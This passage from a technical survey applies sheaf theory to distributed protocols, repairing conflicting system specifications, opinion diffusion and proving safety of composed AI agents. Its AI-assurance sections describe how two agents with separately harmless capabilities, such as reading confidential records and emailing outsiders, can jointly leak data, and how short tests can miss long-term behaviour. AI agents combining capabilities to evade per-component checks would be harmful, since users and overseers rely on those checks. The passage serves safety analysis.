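Felber and Hummes Flores also propose using cohomology to find protocols. They allow integer combinations of outputs at each configuration and calculate H⁰, the combinations that agree along every edge. If H⁰ is nonzero, they conclude that a protocol exists. As in the contextuality calculations, this inference can fail because combinations with negative weights can agree along every edge even when no assignment of single outputs does.

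Their own example shows the problem. Before any messages, a process with input 0 must output 0 in case the other's input is also 0, and a process with input 1 must output 1 for the same reason. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the outputs would therefore have to be (0, 1), which are too far apart. But consider this combination of valid pairs, with a's output first:

(0, ¼) − (½, ¼) + (½, ¾) − (1, ¾) + (1, 1).

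For a, the two terms with ½ cancel, as do the two with 1, leaving only the output 0. For b, the terms with ¼ and ¾ cancel, leaving only 1. The combination therefore agrees with the neighbouring configurations just as the forbidden pair (0, 1) would. A similar combination works for inputs 1 and 0, so H⁰ is nonzero even though no protocol can succeed without communication. The paper states that H⁰ is trivial here, but its calculation covers only single pairs of outputs, not combinations.

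For consensus, the calculation gives the right answer. When the inputs differ, the only valid pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their weights must stay the same along the chain. One end of the chain excludes (1, 1) and the other excludes (0, 0), so both weights must be zero.

The exact test for linear problems that Motta and colleagues describe does not apply to the task sheaf, because the sheaf's data are lists of valid outputs rather than vectors. A computer can still search for a protocol by trying every choice of outputs on larger and larger finite cuts. If there are finitely many possible outputs and some finite cut has a section, the search eventually finds one. If the task is impossible, the search may never end.

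### The topological method

Before the task sheaf, Herlihy and Shavit (1996) found a geometric test for a different kind of system in *The Topological Structure of Asynchronous Computability*. In that system, processes read and write a shared memory, each at its own speed, and all but one may crash. A protocol must be *wait-free*, meaning every process that keeps running finishes within a fixed number of its own steps, whatever the others do.

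In the geometric picture, each possible state of a process is a point. A line joins two states that can occur together, and with three processes, three such states form a triangle. Communication divides these shapes into smaller ones. A task is solvable exactly when some subdivision of the input shape can be mapped to the output shape so that each state goes to an output of the same process and each piece goes to a valid combination of outputs.

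For two processes, this is the indistinguishability graph with vertices and edges exchanged. One round on the lossy link divides the single line for inputs 0 and 1 into three, one for each configuration. In consensus, the valid outputs form two separate lines, one for (0, 0) and one for (1, 1). The three configuration lines form a connected path, which cannot map to the outputs with one end on each line. Attiya and colleagues explain that the lossy link is the two-process case of *iterated immediate snapshot*, a round-based model equivalent to wait-free shared memory. The chain of configurations therefore also rules out consensus between two processes that share memory if either may crash.

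| | Herlihy and Shavit | Felber and Hummes Flores |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | shared memory | messages, which may be lost or delayed |
| Crashes | all but one process may crash | none |
| Termination | within a fixed number of each process's own steps | eventually, perhaps with no fixed limit |
| Test | a map from subdivided inputs to outputs | a section on a cut |

Felber and Hummes Flores leave crashes to future work, but a model with lost messages can sometimes be used in place of one with crashes. *Time is not a Healer, but it Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023) considers processes that work in rounds, where in each round one process's message may fail to reach some or all of the others. It proves that this model is equivalent to several others, including asynchronous shared memory with at most one crash. With two processes, the model is the lossy link.

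For a fixed number of rounds, a section of the task sheaf and a map in the geometric picture contain the same information, because each gives an output for every state of every process. The topological method already covers message passing, since *A Topological Perspective on Distributed Network Algorithms* (2019) gives the corresponding test for networks that exchange messages for r rounds. The task sheaf does not settle any task whose answer was previously unknown, and its two main examples have much simpler proofs. Its main advantage is that one definition covers any pattern of lost or delayed messages, including cases with no limit on how long a decision takes.

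Such cases caused an error in an earlier attempt to extend the topological method. Attiya and colleagues describe a version of the lossy link that excludes just one infinite run, in which both messages arrive in the first round and only b's arrive after that. Consensus is still impossible in this version. However, the geometric picture has infinitely many pieces that approach the missing run without reaching it, and a map that assigns 0 to the pieces on one side of the gap and 1 to those on the other looks like a solution. Attiya and colleagues rule out this false solution by requiring the map to be continuous.

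The edges for earlier decisions have the same effect in the task sheaf. In one run that is still possible, only a's message arrives in the first round and only b's arrive after that. Process b receives one message and then nothing, exactly as in the excluded run. It must decide in some round r of the possible run, so it must make the same decision in every run that matches the excluded one for r rounds. The extra edges record this requirement and so connect the two sides of the gap.

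The topological method has the advantage that established theorems about connectedness and higher-dimensional holes can be used to prove impossibility for larger groups of processes. But for three or more processes, no algorithm can decide for every task whether a wait-free protocol exists. There is also no single theory for all distributed systems. In *Stone Duality Proofs for Colorless Distributed Computability Theorems*, Calk and Godard extend the topological test to a wide class of round-based protocols, but only for tasks that depend on which values occur and not on which process has them. They leave other tasks and asynchronous protocols to future work.

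### Component ensembles

Hernández and Sánchez-Soto apply similar ideas to SCEL, a programming language for robots and other components that form temporary groups, called ensembles. Their paper, dated June 2026, proposes that sheaf cohomology can prove that an ensemble cannot perform its task, without simulating the ensemble's behaviour. It contains definitions, analogies and one example with three robots, but no theorems or proofs.

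Some of the paper's definitions need further conditions. The paper represents a system by the states it can reach after each sequence of actions, with a restriction map that takes each state back to the one it came from. If two states can lead to the same state through the same action, this map is not well defined. The paper also describes a group's overall behaviour as a *colimit*, a general construction for gluing objects together, but does not show that the colimit exists.

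The impossibility claim rests on the earlier example of the terrain boundary, where two of the records disagree about robot A's data. The paper asserts that H¹ is nonzero but does not calculate it. The paper's definitions make the overlap of two groups an open set, so each robot forms an open set by itself. H¹ is zero for every sheaf of groups on such a space.

Hernández and Sánchez-Soto cite the theorem of Felber and Hummes Flores to support their claim, but the two sheaves differ. The robots' sheaf contains their records at one moment, while the task sheaf contains the configurations that could arise in any run. A conflict in the robots' records does not show that mapping the terrain is impossible, since A and C could measure the boundary again.

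## Changing a system so that its parts fit together

An engineer can repair a system whose parts conflict by measuring again, correcting a translation between two parts, rearranging the overlaps into a tree, or adding an operation that several parts perform together.

The obstruction class determines whether changing the data on the parts can make them fit together. If a specification requires three clocks to differ by (3, 4, 7), the class is zero and resetting the clocks is enough. The class of (3, 4, 8) is nonzero, so no clock settings can meet that requirement and the specification has to change.

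| Repair | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data on the parts | Reset the clocks | Cannot remove a nonzero class |
| Correct a translation | Divide by 25.4 instead of 25 | Requires knowing which translation is wrong |
| Rearrange the overlaps into a tree | Give a coordinator all the shared fields | The coordinator may have too many combinations to check |
| Add a joint operation | Add up the differences around a loop in one step | Reveals the conflict, but someone must still change a value |

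Deleting a comparison also turns a loop into a tree, so the remaining requirements fit together. But the system no longer enforces the requirement that the comparison tested.

### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

Heng proves that finding a conflict can be easy even when finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The proof uses agents that each have the value 0 or 1 and are connected by links labelled "same" or "opposite". The spanning-tree test described earlier finds any conflict in time proportional to the size of the network.

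Suppose there is a conflict, and we want to resolve it by changing as few labels as possible. Any choice of values for the agents makes some labels correct and others wrong, and changing the wrong ones makes the network consistent. We therefore choose the values that make the fewest labels wrong.

If every label is "opposite", the values divide the agents into two groups, those with 0 and those with 1. Links between the groups are already correct, and links within a group must change. Therefore

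fewest changes = number of links − most links that can run between two groups.

Finding the last number is the *Max-Cut* problem, which is NP-hard. With five agents all linked to one another, the best division is into groups of two and three. Six of the ten links then run between the groups, so the smallest repair changes four labels. In an irregular network of 100 agents, there are 2⁹⁹ ways to divide the agents, and no known method is fast for every network. Heng notes that finding the smallest repair is also hard for linear constraints in general, since it amounts to decoding an error-correcting code.

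The smallest repair may be the wrong one. In the three reviewers' triangle, changing any one label removes the conflict, so three repairs are equally small, and the labels give no reason to prefer one. Heng recommends checking each change before the system accepts it, because deciding afterwards whose work to change can be much harder.

### Sheaf diffusion

If the data are vectors and we measure a repair by its total squared change, finding the smallest repair is much easier. The parts can even do it themselves by repeatedly moving towards their neighbours. Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, use this process to model people who hold private opinions and express them differently to different neighbours. The restriction maps describe how each person expresses an opinion. The opinions x change according to

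dx/dt = −αLx,

where L is the sheaf Laplacian and α > 0 sets the speed. Each person needs to know only what their neighbours express to them.

The table shows this process for the four thermometers from earlier, with readings in degrees Celsius. At each step, every thermometer subtracts its own reading from each of the other three and adds 0.1 times the sum of these differences to its own.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
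|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 20.50 | 20.20 | 24.00 |
| 1 | 20.47 | 20.77 | 20.59 | 22.87 |
| 5 | 21.08 | 21.12 | 21.10 | 21.39 |
| Limit | 21.18 | 21.18 | 21.18 | 21.18 |

Hansen and Ghrist prove that diffusion always converges to the global section nearest the starting data, measured by total squared change. The proof splits the data into components along the eigenvectors of L. A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−αλt), so only the components with λ = 0 remain, and these make up a global section. Convergence is slower when the smallest positive eigenvalue is smaller, which is why a ring of 100 agents takes about 760 times as long to settle as a ring of three.

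Hernández and Sánchez-Soto describe the limit as the optimal fused estimate, but add that the method depends entirely on choosing the right restriction maps. Even with the right maps, the estimate can be poor. The three thermometers that nearly agreed averaged 20.23 °C, and the faulty one pulled the result up by almost a degree. Since all four readings now match, comparing them can no longer reveal the fault.

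If the only global section is zero, diffusion sends all the data to zero. This happens to three agents who hold real numbers and must satisfy A = B, B = C and A = −C. They end up satisfying all three constraints but lose all their original information.

Agreement can also be dangerous. Suppose two robots are carrying a table towards a pillar. One plans to pass the pillar on the left (−1) and the other on the right (+1). Diffusion brings both values to 0, which takes the robots straight into the pillar. Either original plan would have been safe if both robots had followed it.

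Some data may have to stay fixed. *Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* (Bosca and Ghrist, 2026) studies systems in which each agent can fix some components of its data and change the rest. If one agent stays at 0, another stays at 1, and a third compares itself with both, the third settles at ½ and still disagrees with each by ½. In general, the free data settle where the total squared disagreement is as small as the fixed data allow. The fixed data also determine an obstruction class, which is zero exactly when some choice of the free data removes all disagreement.

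### Changing the translations instead

Hansen and Ghrist also consider the opposite case, in which people keep their opinions and change how they express them. They call this "learning to lie". In their example, one person has the opinion −4, the other has +1, and both begin by expressing their opinions exactly. The process finds the nearest restriction maps that make the expressed opinions equal. These multiply the first opinion by −3/17 and the second by 12/17, so both people express about 0.71, and the first appears to mildly support something they strongly oppose.

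Engineers can make the same mistake when they correct a translation. In the beam example, Fabrication converted 1000 mm to 40 inches by dividing by 25, and Cost correctly converted this to 1.016 m. If Cost changed its factor from 0.0254 to 0.025, the loop would return exactly 1 m and pass the consistency check, but a beam cut to 40 real inches would still be 1.6 cm too long. The engineers could avoid this by checking two of the conversions against an outside standard and freezing them, so that the loop determines the third. Bosca and Ghrist's model allows this, since any chosen set of maps can stay fixed while the others adapt.

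Their model also lets opinions and maps change together. If the maps adapt much faster than the opinions, the expressed disagreement can vanish while the opinions hardly move. For an agent that holds a single number x, the equations keep the quantity

x²/α − (sum of the squares of the agent's maps)/β

constant, where α is the speed at which opinions change and β the speed at which maps change. If β is 100 times α, a change of 1 in the sum of squares goes with a change of only 0.01 in x². An observer who sees only what the agents express cannot tell this outcome from a real change of mind.

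### Adding a joint operation

Filling in a triangle removes the class of (3, 4, 8), but the clocks still cannot satisfy these differences. Filling it helps because three agents with a joint operation can calculate the loop sum, −1, in one step and learn that there is a conflict and how large a correction it needs. Adding more pairwise links does not remove the class, because a graph without filled triangles places no condition on the data around a loop.

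Motta and colleagues tested how much a joint operation helps in two small models, without using language-model agents. A program went through every possible input and found the best score that any deterministic one-round protocol could achieve.

In the first model, six agents form a ring, and each holds a whole number from −2 to 2. The numbers are the differences required along the ring's links, so they are consistent exactly when they add up to 0. They do for 1,751 of the 15,625 possible inputs. Agent 0 must decide whether the numbers are consistent and, if not, state the correction to one fixed link that would make them consistent. It can receive only five bits.

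| System | Correct decisions | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise links and a joint operation | 100% | 100% |
| All pairwise links | 88.80% | 26.63% |
| Links around the ring only | 88.79% | 16.87% |
| Always answering "inconsistent" | 88.79% | – |

The best pairwise system decided only one more input correctly than a system that always answers "inconsistent". Agent 0 must know each of the other five numbers exactly to be certain of the total, and each number takes three bits, or 15 bits in all. If an agent sent the same message for two different values of its number, the other numbers could make the total 0 for one value and not for the other. The joint operation delivers only the total, which has 25 possible values and fits into five bits.

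The joint operation therefore supplies exactly the number that both tasks require, and the model does not count the resources used to collect the inputs. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that counting resources differently could change the result. The limit of one round also matters, because in five rounds the agents could pass a running total around the ring in messages of at most five bits, and agent 0 could solve both tasks without a joint operation. On a control task that required the sum of only two numbers, every system scored 100%.

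The second model tests whether joint operations among three agents can replace one among four. Each pair of agents has an unknown number, and each group of three has a prescribed signed total for its three pairs. If we draw the four agents as the corners of a tetrahedron, the pairs are its edges and the groups of three are its faces. Each edge belongs to two faces, so its number appears twice, with opposite signs, in the signed sum of the four totals. Suitable numbers therefore exist only if that sum is 0. The obstruction now lies in H² because the totals are assigned to triangles.

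Each agent holds −1, 0 or 1 for each of its three faces, and a face's prescribed total is the sum of its agents' values. This gives 531,441 inputs, of which 13.88% are consistent, so always answering "inconsistent" is right for 86.12% of them. The table shows the best pairwise scores.

| Bits agent 0 can receive | Correct decisions | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.84% | 46.66% |
| 6 | 92.95% | 62.99% |
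| 7 | 94.53% | 71.93% |
| 8 | 96.81% | 84.01% |

Adding all four three-agent operations did not improve any of these scores, but one four-agent operation solved both tasks with five bits. A three-agent operation uses three bits to give agent 0 the total for one face, which includes a value agent 0 already knows. Another agent can instead use three bits to report its entire contribution to the signed sum. Three such messages would solve the task exactly, but they would take nine bits.

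Motta and colleagues also removed two of the three-agent operations from the successful system and, in a separate test, cut its budget from eight bits to five. It still scored 100% both times. However, neither change reduced capacity by exactly as much as removing the four-agent operation did, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of filling the class from that of having more capacity. Motta and colleagues have published predictions for learning agents but have not tested them.

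### Combining local repairs into a global one

In a large software system, each team may be able to repair its own part in several ways. Nakahata (2026), in *SAGA*, gives a condition for some combination of these repairs to work for the whole system. Choose one local repair pᵢ for each part and measure the differences on the overlaps:

rᵢⱼ = pⱼ − pᵢ.

The class of r in H¹ does not depend on which local repairs we choose. Nakahata proves that a global repair exists exactly when this class is zero, under these main assumptions:

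- Every part has at least one local repair.
- On each part and overlap, exactly one correction leads from any repair to any other. Corrections can be added and undone, and their order does not matter.
- Correcting a repair and then restricting it to an overlap gives the same result as restricting both first.
- Local repairs that agree on every overlap come from exactly one global repair.

If the class is zero, there are corrections aᵢ with rᵢⱼ = aⱼ − aᵢ. Subtracting aᵢ from each pᵢ gives local repairs that agree on every overlap, so by the last assumption they combine into a global repair. Conversely, if a global repair exists, let the correction aᵢ be pᵢ minus the global repair's restriction to part i. Then rᵢⱼ = aⱼ − aᵢ, so the class is zero.

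The class can be nonzero because different parts may have different descriptions of the same overlap. In Nakahata's example, four parts form a ring, and each has two repairs, labelled 0 and 1. One restriction map swaps the labels, and the others leave them unchanged. Using repair 0 in every part leaves one mismatched overlap. Changing the repair in one part switches both of its overlaps between matching and mismatched, so the number of mismatches stays odd and can't be zero.

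The last assumption is the sheaf condition, which rules out failures like the one in the shared budget example. Nakahata leaves for future work the question of which properties of a software architecture guarantee this condition. The theorem also does not cover edits whose order matters.

Nakahata's main result is that engineers can calculate the same class from the equations the software must satisfy. This requires that a combination of repairs count as no change exactly when it has no effect on the equations, and that the repairs be able to produce every discrepancy the equations can express. Nakahata's later *Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* (2026) still requires a sheaf condition and extends the theory to a wider range of software changes.

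Nakahata also applied a diagnostic tool, ArchSig, to train-ticket, an open-source booking system with 42 services. Three of the services handle refunds differently. One rounds 80% of the ticket price to two decimal places, another uses exact decimal arithmetic, and the third stores the price as text. For a 12.33 ticket, the first refunds 9.86 and the second 9.864. Nakahata found no place in the code that reconciles all three services, so left the triangle empty. ArchSig reported an obstruction, which disappeared in a hypothetical version where all three services used the same rounding rule.

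This case is weaker evidence than the theorem. ArchSig records only whether two services differ, so three different conventions give three mismatches, an odd number. If each service reported one refund amount, the numerical differences would add up to zero around the loop, as they do for any clock readings. The obstruction therefore comes from recording the differences as yes or no. In the hypothetical version, ArchSig passed the system even though a mismatch with another service remained. That service's links are not part of any loop, so a local correction could remove the mismatch, but nobody had made one.

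## Stating assurances about AI components as a gluing problem

Repair begins after someone has found a conflict. A developer who assembles a system from AI components has the harder task of showing in advance that the system cannot behave unacceptably, using evidence that mostly covers one component at a time. A *component assurance* is a claim, with evidence, that one component behaves acceptably under stated assumptions. A *system guarantee* is a claim that every behaviour of the assembled system is acceptable.

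### From components to parts

*Temporal Type Theory* (Schultz and Spivak, 2017) describes a heating system with three components, each with its own assurance. The thermostat signals the furnace when the room is too cold, the furnace heats the air at a known rate when it receives the signal, and the room loses heat no faster than some maximum rate. The system guarantee is that the temperature stays within certain bounds. The table shows such a case in sheaf terms.

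| Sheaf term | Meaning for assurances |
|---|---|
| Part | A component, with all the variables it reads or sets |
| Data on a part | The behaviours that the component's assurance allows |
| Overlap | An interface, meaning the variables that two components share |
| Restriction map | Keep the record of the shared variables and drop the rest |
| Compatible family | One allowed behaviour for each component, matching at every interface |
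| Global section | One behaviour of the whole system that fits every assurance |

A part can also be a test condition. Suppose evaluators test an AI agent with a browser and a code interpreter, then with the code interpreter and email, then with the browser and email. Each part is a pair of tools, like the pairs of measurements that Alice and Bob can make, and no test includes all three.

In either case, the data on a part must include everything the component could do there. Testers usually see only some of those behaviours.

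### Some joint behaviour or every joint behaviour

Write Aᵢ for the set of behaviours that the assurance for part Uᵢ allows. A global section exists if

there is a joint behaviour s with s|Uᵢ in Aᵢ for every i.

A system guarantee has a different form:

for every joint behaviour s, if s|Uᵢ is in Aᵢ for every i, then s is safe.

A global section shows only that the components have at least one joint behavior consistent with all the assurances, whereas the guarantee concerns all their possible joint behaviors.

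A gluing failure can make a guarantee vacuously true. Suppose three components come with the three reviewers' requirements, A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. No joint behaviour meets all three, so the guarantee that every such behaviour is safe holds whatever "safe" means. Schultz and Spivak define a system guarantee in the same "for every" form, so conflicting assurances imply any guarantee under their definition too.

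Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, asks for two bounds on what a system can do. Everything it can do must be on a list of permitted behaviours, and it must be able to do everything on a shorter list of required behaviours. Without the list of required behaviours, a system that refuses every task would pass.

A modeller can still use the methods for finding global sections to test a guarantee by adding one more part to the model. This part contains the variables in the safety requirement, and its data are the unsafe behaviours. A global section of the enlarged model is an unsafe joint behaviour that every assurance allows, so the guarantee holds exactly when no global section exists.

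This reverses the meaning of an obstruction. If two components have the assurances A = B and B = C, and the system is unsafe when A ≠ C, the enlarged model is the reviewers' triangle. Its nonzero class, which was a bad sign before, now proves that the system is safe. A zero class is still inconclusive.

Conflicting assurances also leave no global section, so the modeller should search twice. The search should find a joint behaviour without the extra part and none with it. Model checkers, which are programs that look for a proof or a counterexample, already run the second kind of search without sheaf theory.

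### When component assurances are enough

Component assurances give a system guarantee under three conditions:

1. Behaviours glue, so every compatible family of local behaviours comes from exactly one joint behaviour.
2. Safety is local. Each part has a set Sᵢ of safe behaviours, and a joint behaviour is safe exactly when its restriction to each part is in Sᵢ.
3. Each assurance allows only safe behaviours, so Aᵢ lies inside Sᵢ.

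To see why, suppose a joint behaviour fits all the assurances. Its restriction to each part i is in Aᵢ and therefore in Sᵢ, so the joint behaviour is safe.

The argument never uses gluing, but gluing matters because engineers usually reason from local records. If some compatible families do not come from any joint behaviour, engineers may worry about a combination that cannot happen, or approve a system that cannot run. If two joint behaviours look the same on every part and only one of them is safe, then safety is not local.

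Whether safety can be checked part by part depends on the parts chosen. Schultz and Spivak consider a quantity that must never be lower than it was five or more seconds earlier. A test window shorter than five seconds contains no two moments that far apart, so every record passes. A steadily falling altitude passes in every four-second window, and the windows agree where they overlap, but the full record violates the requirement. Windows somewhat longer than five seconds would reveal the fall. Another of their requirements is that a quantity never vary by more than 5 in total. No fixed window length is enough to check this, because a slow enough drift passes in every window.

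Schultz and Spivak deal with this by changing what counts as a cover. In their model, the windows from 0 to 4 and from 2 to 6 do not cover the period from 0 to 6, because neither contains the stretch from 1 to 5. The sheaf condition therefore no longer requires the long-term property to follow from short tests. An evaluator who tests an AI agent in short sessions has the same problem with any requirement about the agent's behaviour over weeks.

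Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement that is not local with stricter requirements that are. For example, two agents who share a budget of 10 can each accept a quota of 5. If they spend whole numbers, 66 pairs of amounts stay within the budget, but the quotas allow only 36 of them. The quotas exclude the other 30, such as 7 and 0, even though they are safe.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) propose a method for reducing this loss for learning agents. In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the choice of 1 by both is unsafe. The team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. But if agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose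 1. The method searches for sets of commitments that together imply the safety requirement, and the agents learn which set earns the most.

The alternative is to keep the shared requirement and make a parent component responsible for it. Gopinath proves a general theorem for this approach and checks it in Lean. The components form a hierarchy in which each parent has a rule about the joint state of its children, such as a limit on their total spending. The whole hierarchy meets the top-level specification if every component at the bottom meets its own specification and there is a proof that every parent's rule still holds after any step its children take, together or alone. Gopinath stresses that stating a rule does not prove that it will still hold after these steps. Applying the theorem to deployed AI is still a proposal, since it would require a proof that the running software matches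 the mathematical model.

### Four failures

The table applies both searches to four ways in which a system can fail although each component has an assurance.

| Failure | Search for any joint behaviour | Search for an unsafe joint behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents exceed a shared budget | finds one, so misses the fault | finds one, so reveals the fault |
| Two harmless capabilities combine into a harmful one | finds one, so misses the fault | finds one, so reveals the fault |
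| The components' assumptions conflict | finds none, so reveals the fault | finds none, so misses the fault |
| An agent lacks the information to act safely | finds one, so misses the fault | finds none, so misses the fault |

In the budget example, each agent's assurance is that it spends no more than 10, and the agents share no variables. Comparing overlaps cannot reveal anything, and neither can cohomology, since there is no loop. The second search finds the spends of 6 and 6, but only because the modeller has added a part that contains both amounts and the limit. By then the modeller already knows which requirement the components lack. Heng proves that independent checks cannot protect any shared budget, and recommends quotas or a ledger that checks the total before accepting a spend. (In Heng's experiments, showing agents the running total was not enough.)

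*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. An agent with both u₁ and u₂ also gains f, which is forbidden. One agent has only u₁ and another has only u₂, so neither can reach f alone, but together they can. For example, u₁ could be the ability to read confidential records and u₂ the ability to email people outside the company.

In this example, the local data {u₁} and {u₂} glue without conflict into {u₁, u₂}. The danger comes from a rule about the combination, which the second search can use only if some part of the model contains u₁, u₂ and f together.

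The failure requires a rule with at least two inputs, because if every rule had one input, a team could reach only what some member could reach alone. Spera found rules with several inputs in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks. This shows that agents' tasks often combine capabilities, but not how often the combination is dangerous.

Spera concludes that no architecture can rely on component checks alone. That is correct if the checks test only whether each component can reach f by itself. But an assurance can also restrict how a component interacts with others. For example, if the second agent never emails anything it received from the first, this leak cannot happen.

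If the rules are known, a sheaf is unnecessary here. A program can pool the agents' capabilities and apply the rules until no new capabilities appear, in time proportional to the size of the rule list. Finding the rules is harder, and a sheaf model does not supply them.

Two assurances can both be true even if their assumptions conflict, but then at least one of them never applies. For example, a coding agent's assurance might depend on a shared file staying locked while the agent works, and a testing agent's assurance might depend on the same file staying unlocked.

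The result of the search depends on how the modeller writes the assurances. "If the file is locked, the code is correct" allows any behaviour when the file is unlocked, so the search finds a joint behaviour and misses the conflict. The modeller should instead include only behaviours in which the assumption holds, so that the two agents' data disagree about the file and comparing them reveals the conflict. Sheaf methods best handle failures in which three components' assumptions conflict in the way the three reviewers' requirements do. Comparing pairs can miss such a conflict, but the obstruction class reveals it.

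### Missing information

An assurance about an agent may also be impossible to meet with the information the agent has. Suppose every situation has a safe action, and the assurance is that the agent takes one. Every behaviour this allows is safe, so neither search finds a problem. But if two situations look the same to the agent and no action is safe in both, no agent with that information can meet the assurance.

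Heng gives the exact condition. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation x. A deterministic policy that always acts validly exists exactly when, for every observation y,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations x that produce y.

The agent takes the same action in every situation that produces y, so that action must be valid in all of them. Conversely, if each observation has such an action, the policy can choose it.

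A sheaf can express this condition if its parts are possible situations instead of components, as in the task sheaf of Felber and Hummes Flores. For a single agent, that sheaf has a section exactly when Heng's condition holds. Comparing situations in pairs is again not enough. If three situations look alike and their valid actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair shares a valid action, but no action is valid in all three.

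Choosing at random helps only partly. In this example, an agent that picks a, b or c with equal probability acts validly two-thirds of the time in every situation. But suppose k situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent's probabilities are the same in all k situations, so its success rates add up to at most 1, and the worst is at most 1/k.

With ten such situations, the limit is 10%. Heng shows that, for k situations, a hint of b bits raises the limit to at most 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten situations, this is 20% with one bit, 33% with two and 50% with three, and four bits are enough to identify the situation. Adding agents does not help if they only talk to one another, because every message depends on what they have already observed together. A tool helps if its result distinguishes the situations.

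The same limit applies to software that checks an agent's actions. Suppose a program stores only whether a team has any of its 20 permitted command runs left. It cannot distinguish one remaining run from ten, so it can safely approve only requests for a single run. Storing the number of runs left fixes this. Heng proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of facts to store is NP-hard in general, but also gives a procedure that finds a sufficient set, not necessarily the smallest, whenever the available facts include one.

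### Proving that an aircraft reaches a safe altitude

Schultz and Spivak give a complete proof of a system guarantee in a logic based on sheaves. The problem came from a NASA-funded project with Honeywell researchers on keeping aircraft safely apart. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) describes the goal as proving that aircraft stay apart if the pilot, the aircraft and at least one of three radars keep to their contracts. The published proof covers a much simpler case, in which one aircraft must climb to a safe altitude.

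The model has four assurances:

- The altitude is never negative, and the safety margin is greater than zero.
- The collision-avoidance system orders a climb when the altitude is below the safe altitude plus the margin, and level flight when it is above.
- The aircraft climbs at a fixed rate or flies level, as the pilot commands.
- The pilot passes on each order after a fixed delay.

From these, Schultz and Spivak prove that the aircraft is at or above the safe altitude at all times after

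delay + safe altitude / climb rate.

If the safe altitude is 1,000 m, the climb rate 10 m per second and the delay 5 seconds, this is 105 seconds.

The aircraft never descends in this model, so if it is above 1,000 m after 100 seconds, it stays there. Otherwise it is below 1,000 m plus the margin and must have been below that level the whole time, so the system has ordered a climb for all 100 seconds. The pilot passes this order on 5 seconds late, so the aircraft climbs from second 5 to second 105 and gains 1,000 m. Because the margin makes the two cases overlap, the proof does not require deciding whether the altitude is exactly at the limit.

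Sheaves describe all the parts of this proof in the same way. The altitude changes continuously, the commands are discrete and the pilot is modelled as a delay, but each is represented by a set of possible behaviours for every length of time, and each behaviour can be restricted to a shorter period. *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts* (Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan, 2018) develops the approach for larger systems whose subsystems engineers model in different ways. *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (2016) proves that if each machine satisfies a contract, then any way of connecting the machines satisfies the combined contract.

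The proof involves no cohomology and no search for a global section. Schultz and Spivak call their logic "wildly undecidable", meaning no program can settle every question in it, so a person or a proof-writing AI has to find each proof.

The proof would still hold if an AI system replaced the pilot, provided that the AI passed on every order after the fixed delay. Tests can support that assumption but cannot show that it is always true.

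### Interacting state machines

In a series of blog posts republished by the CyberCat Institute, Jade Master proposes a way to check one component while others interfere with it. Each component is a state machine, and an edge joins two machines if the state of one can change the state of the other. Suppose machine x starts in a state in a set I and must stay within a set P. The method checks whether the other machines can push x out of P.

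For example, a scheduling agent might remain in its normal state forever if left alone. But its normal operation could overload a second agent, which could then make the scheduler fail. We can find this failure by following the path from the scheduler to the second agent and back, but not by checking only the scheduler.

Master turns each edge into a map that takes a set of states to all the states that could result, and composes these maps along paths. The claim, whose proof Master calls "half-completed", is that x is safe exactly when every path from x back to x takes I into P. The definition needs a small correction, because as written it treats any change in another machine as a departure from P. If we count only the states of x, the claim follows directly, since a state of x is reachable exactly when some path leads to it.

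In this model each change depends on the state of a single machine, so the model cannot express a rule that needs two machines to be in particular states at the same time, as in Spera's example. A modeller could merge the two machines into one whose states are pairs, but merging ten machines with ten states each gives ten billion states. Master also gives no estimate of how much work the method saves over an ordinary search of the whole system.

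### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers already have a method for combining claims about components. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs if A holds. For two contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′), *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the combined guarantee as

(A implies G) and (A′ implies G′),

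and the combined assumption as

(A and A′) or (A and not G) or (A′ and not G′).

The combined assumption covers only situations in which both assumptions hold or a component has broken its own contract. If A and A′ exclude each other, as with the locked and unlocked file, only situations with a broken contract remain. The formula therefore shows the conflict between the two agents' assumptions without reference to sheaves.

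After combining contracts, engineers remove the variables used only between components. This is the same as joining all the local data and restricting the result to the variables that outsiders can see. A sheaf model would therefore duplicate most of contract theory. It would add the results about overlaps, which show when comparing pairs is enough, and the obstruction class, which can prove that a long loop of assumptions is inconsistent.

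Contracts can also depend on one another in a circle. Suppose each of two robots has a contract to stay in its lane as long as the other does. If both leave their lanes at once, neither has broken its contract, and a search for unsafe joint behaviours would find this case. The circle is harmless if each robot instead stays in its lane until at least one step after the other has left, because then neither can be the first to leave. Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on one another in a circle, but certify all their commitments together instead of one at a time. According to them, the closest earlier method avoided circles by ordering the agents so that each relied only on those before it.

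For AI agents, contracts may be easier to obtain for the software around the model than for the model itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves a theorem that combines local guarantees about an agent's tools into a global one. The tools must meet a compatibility condition, and isolating them from the agent makes the result hold whatever the agent computes or requests. A routine that does not decompose into such pieces needs a separate proof about the full state.

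### Safety cases

Most claims about AI systems are less exact than these contracts. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence, and an argument explains why the support is sufficient. In aviation or nuclear engineering, the smaller claims often concern components.

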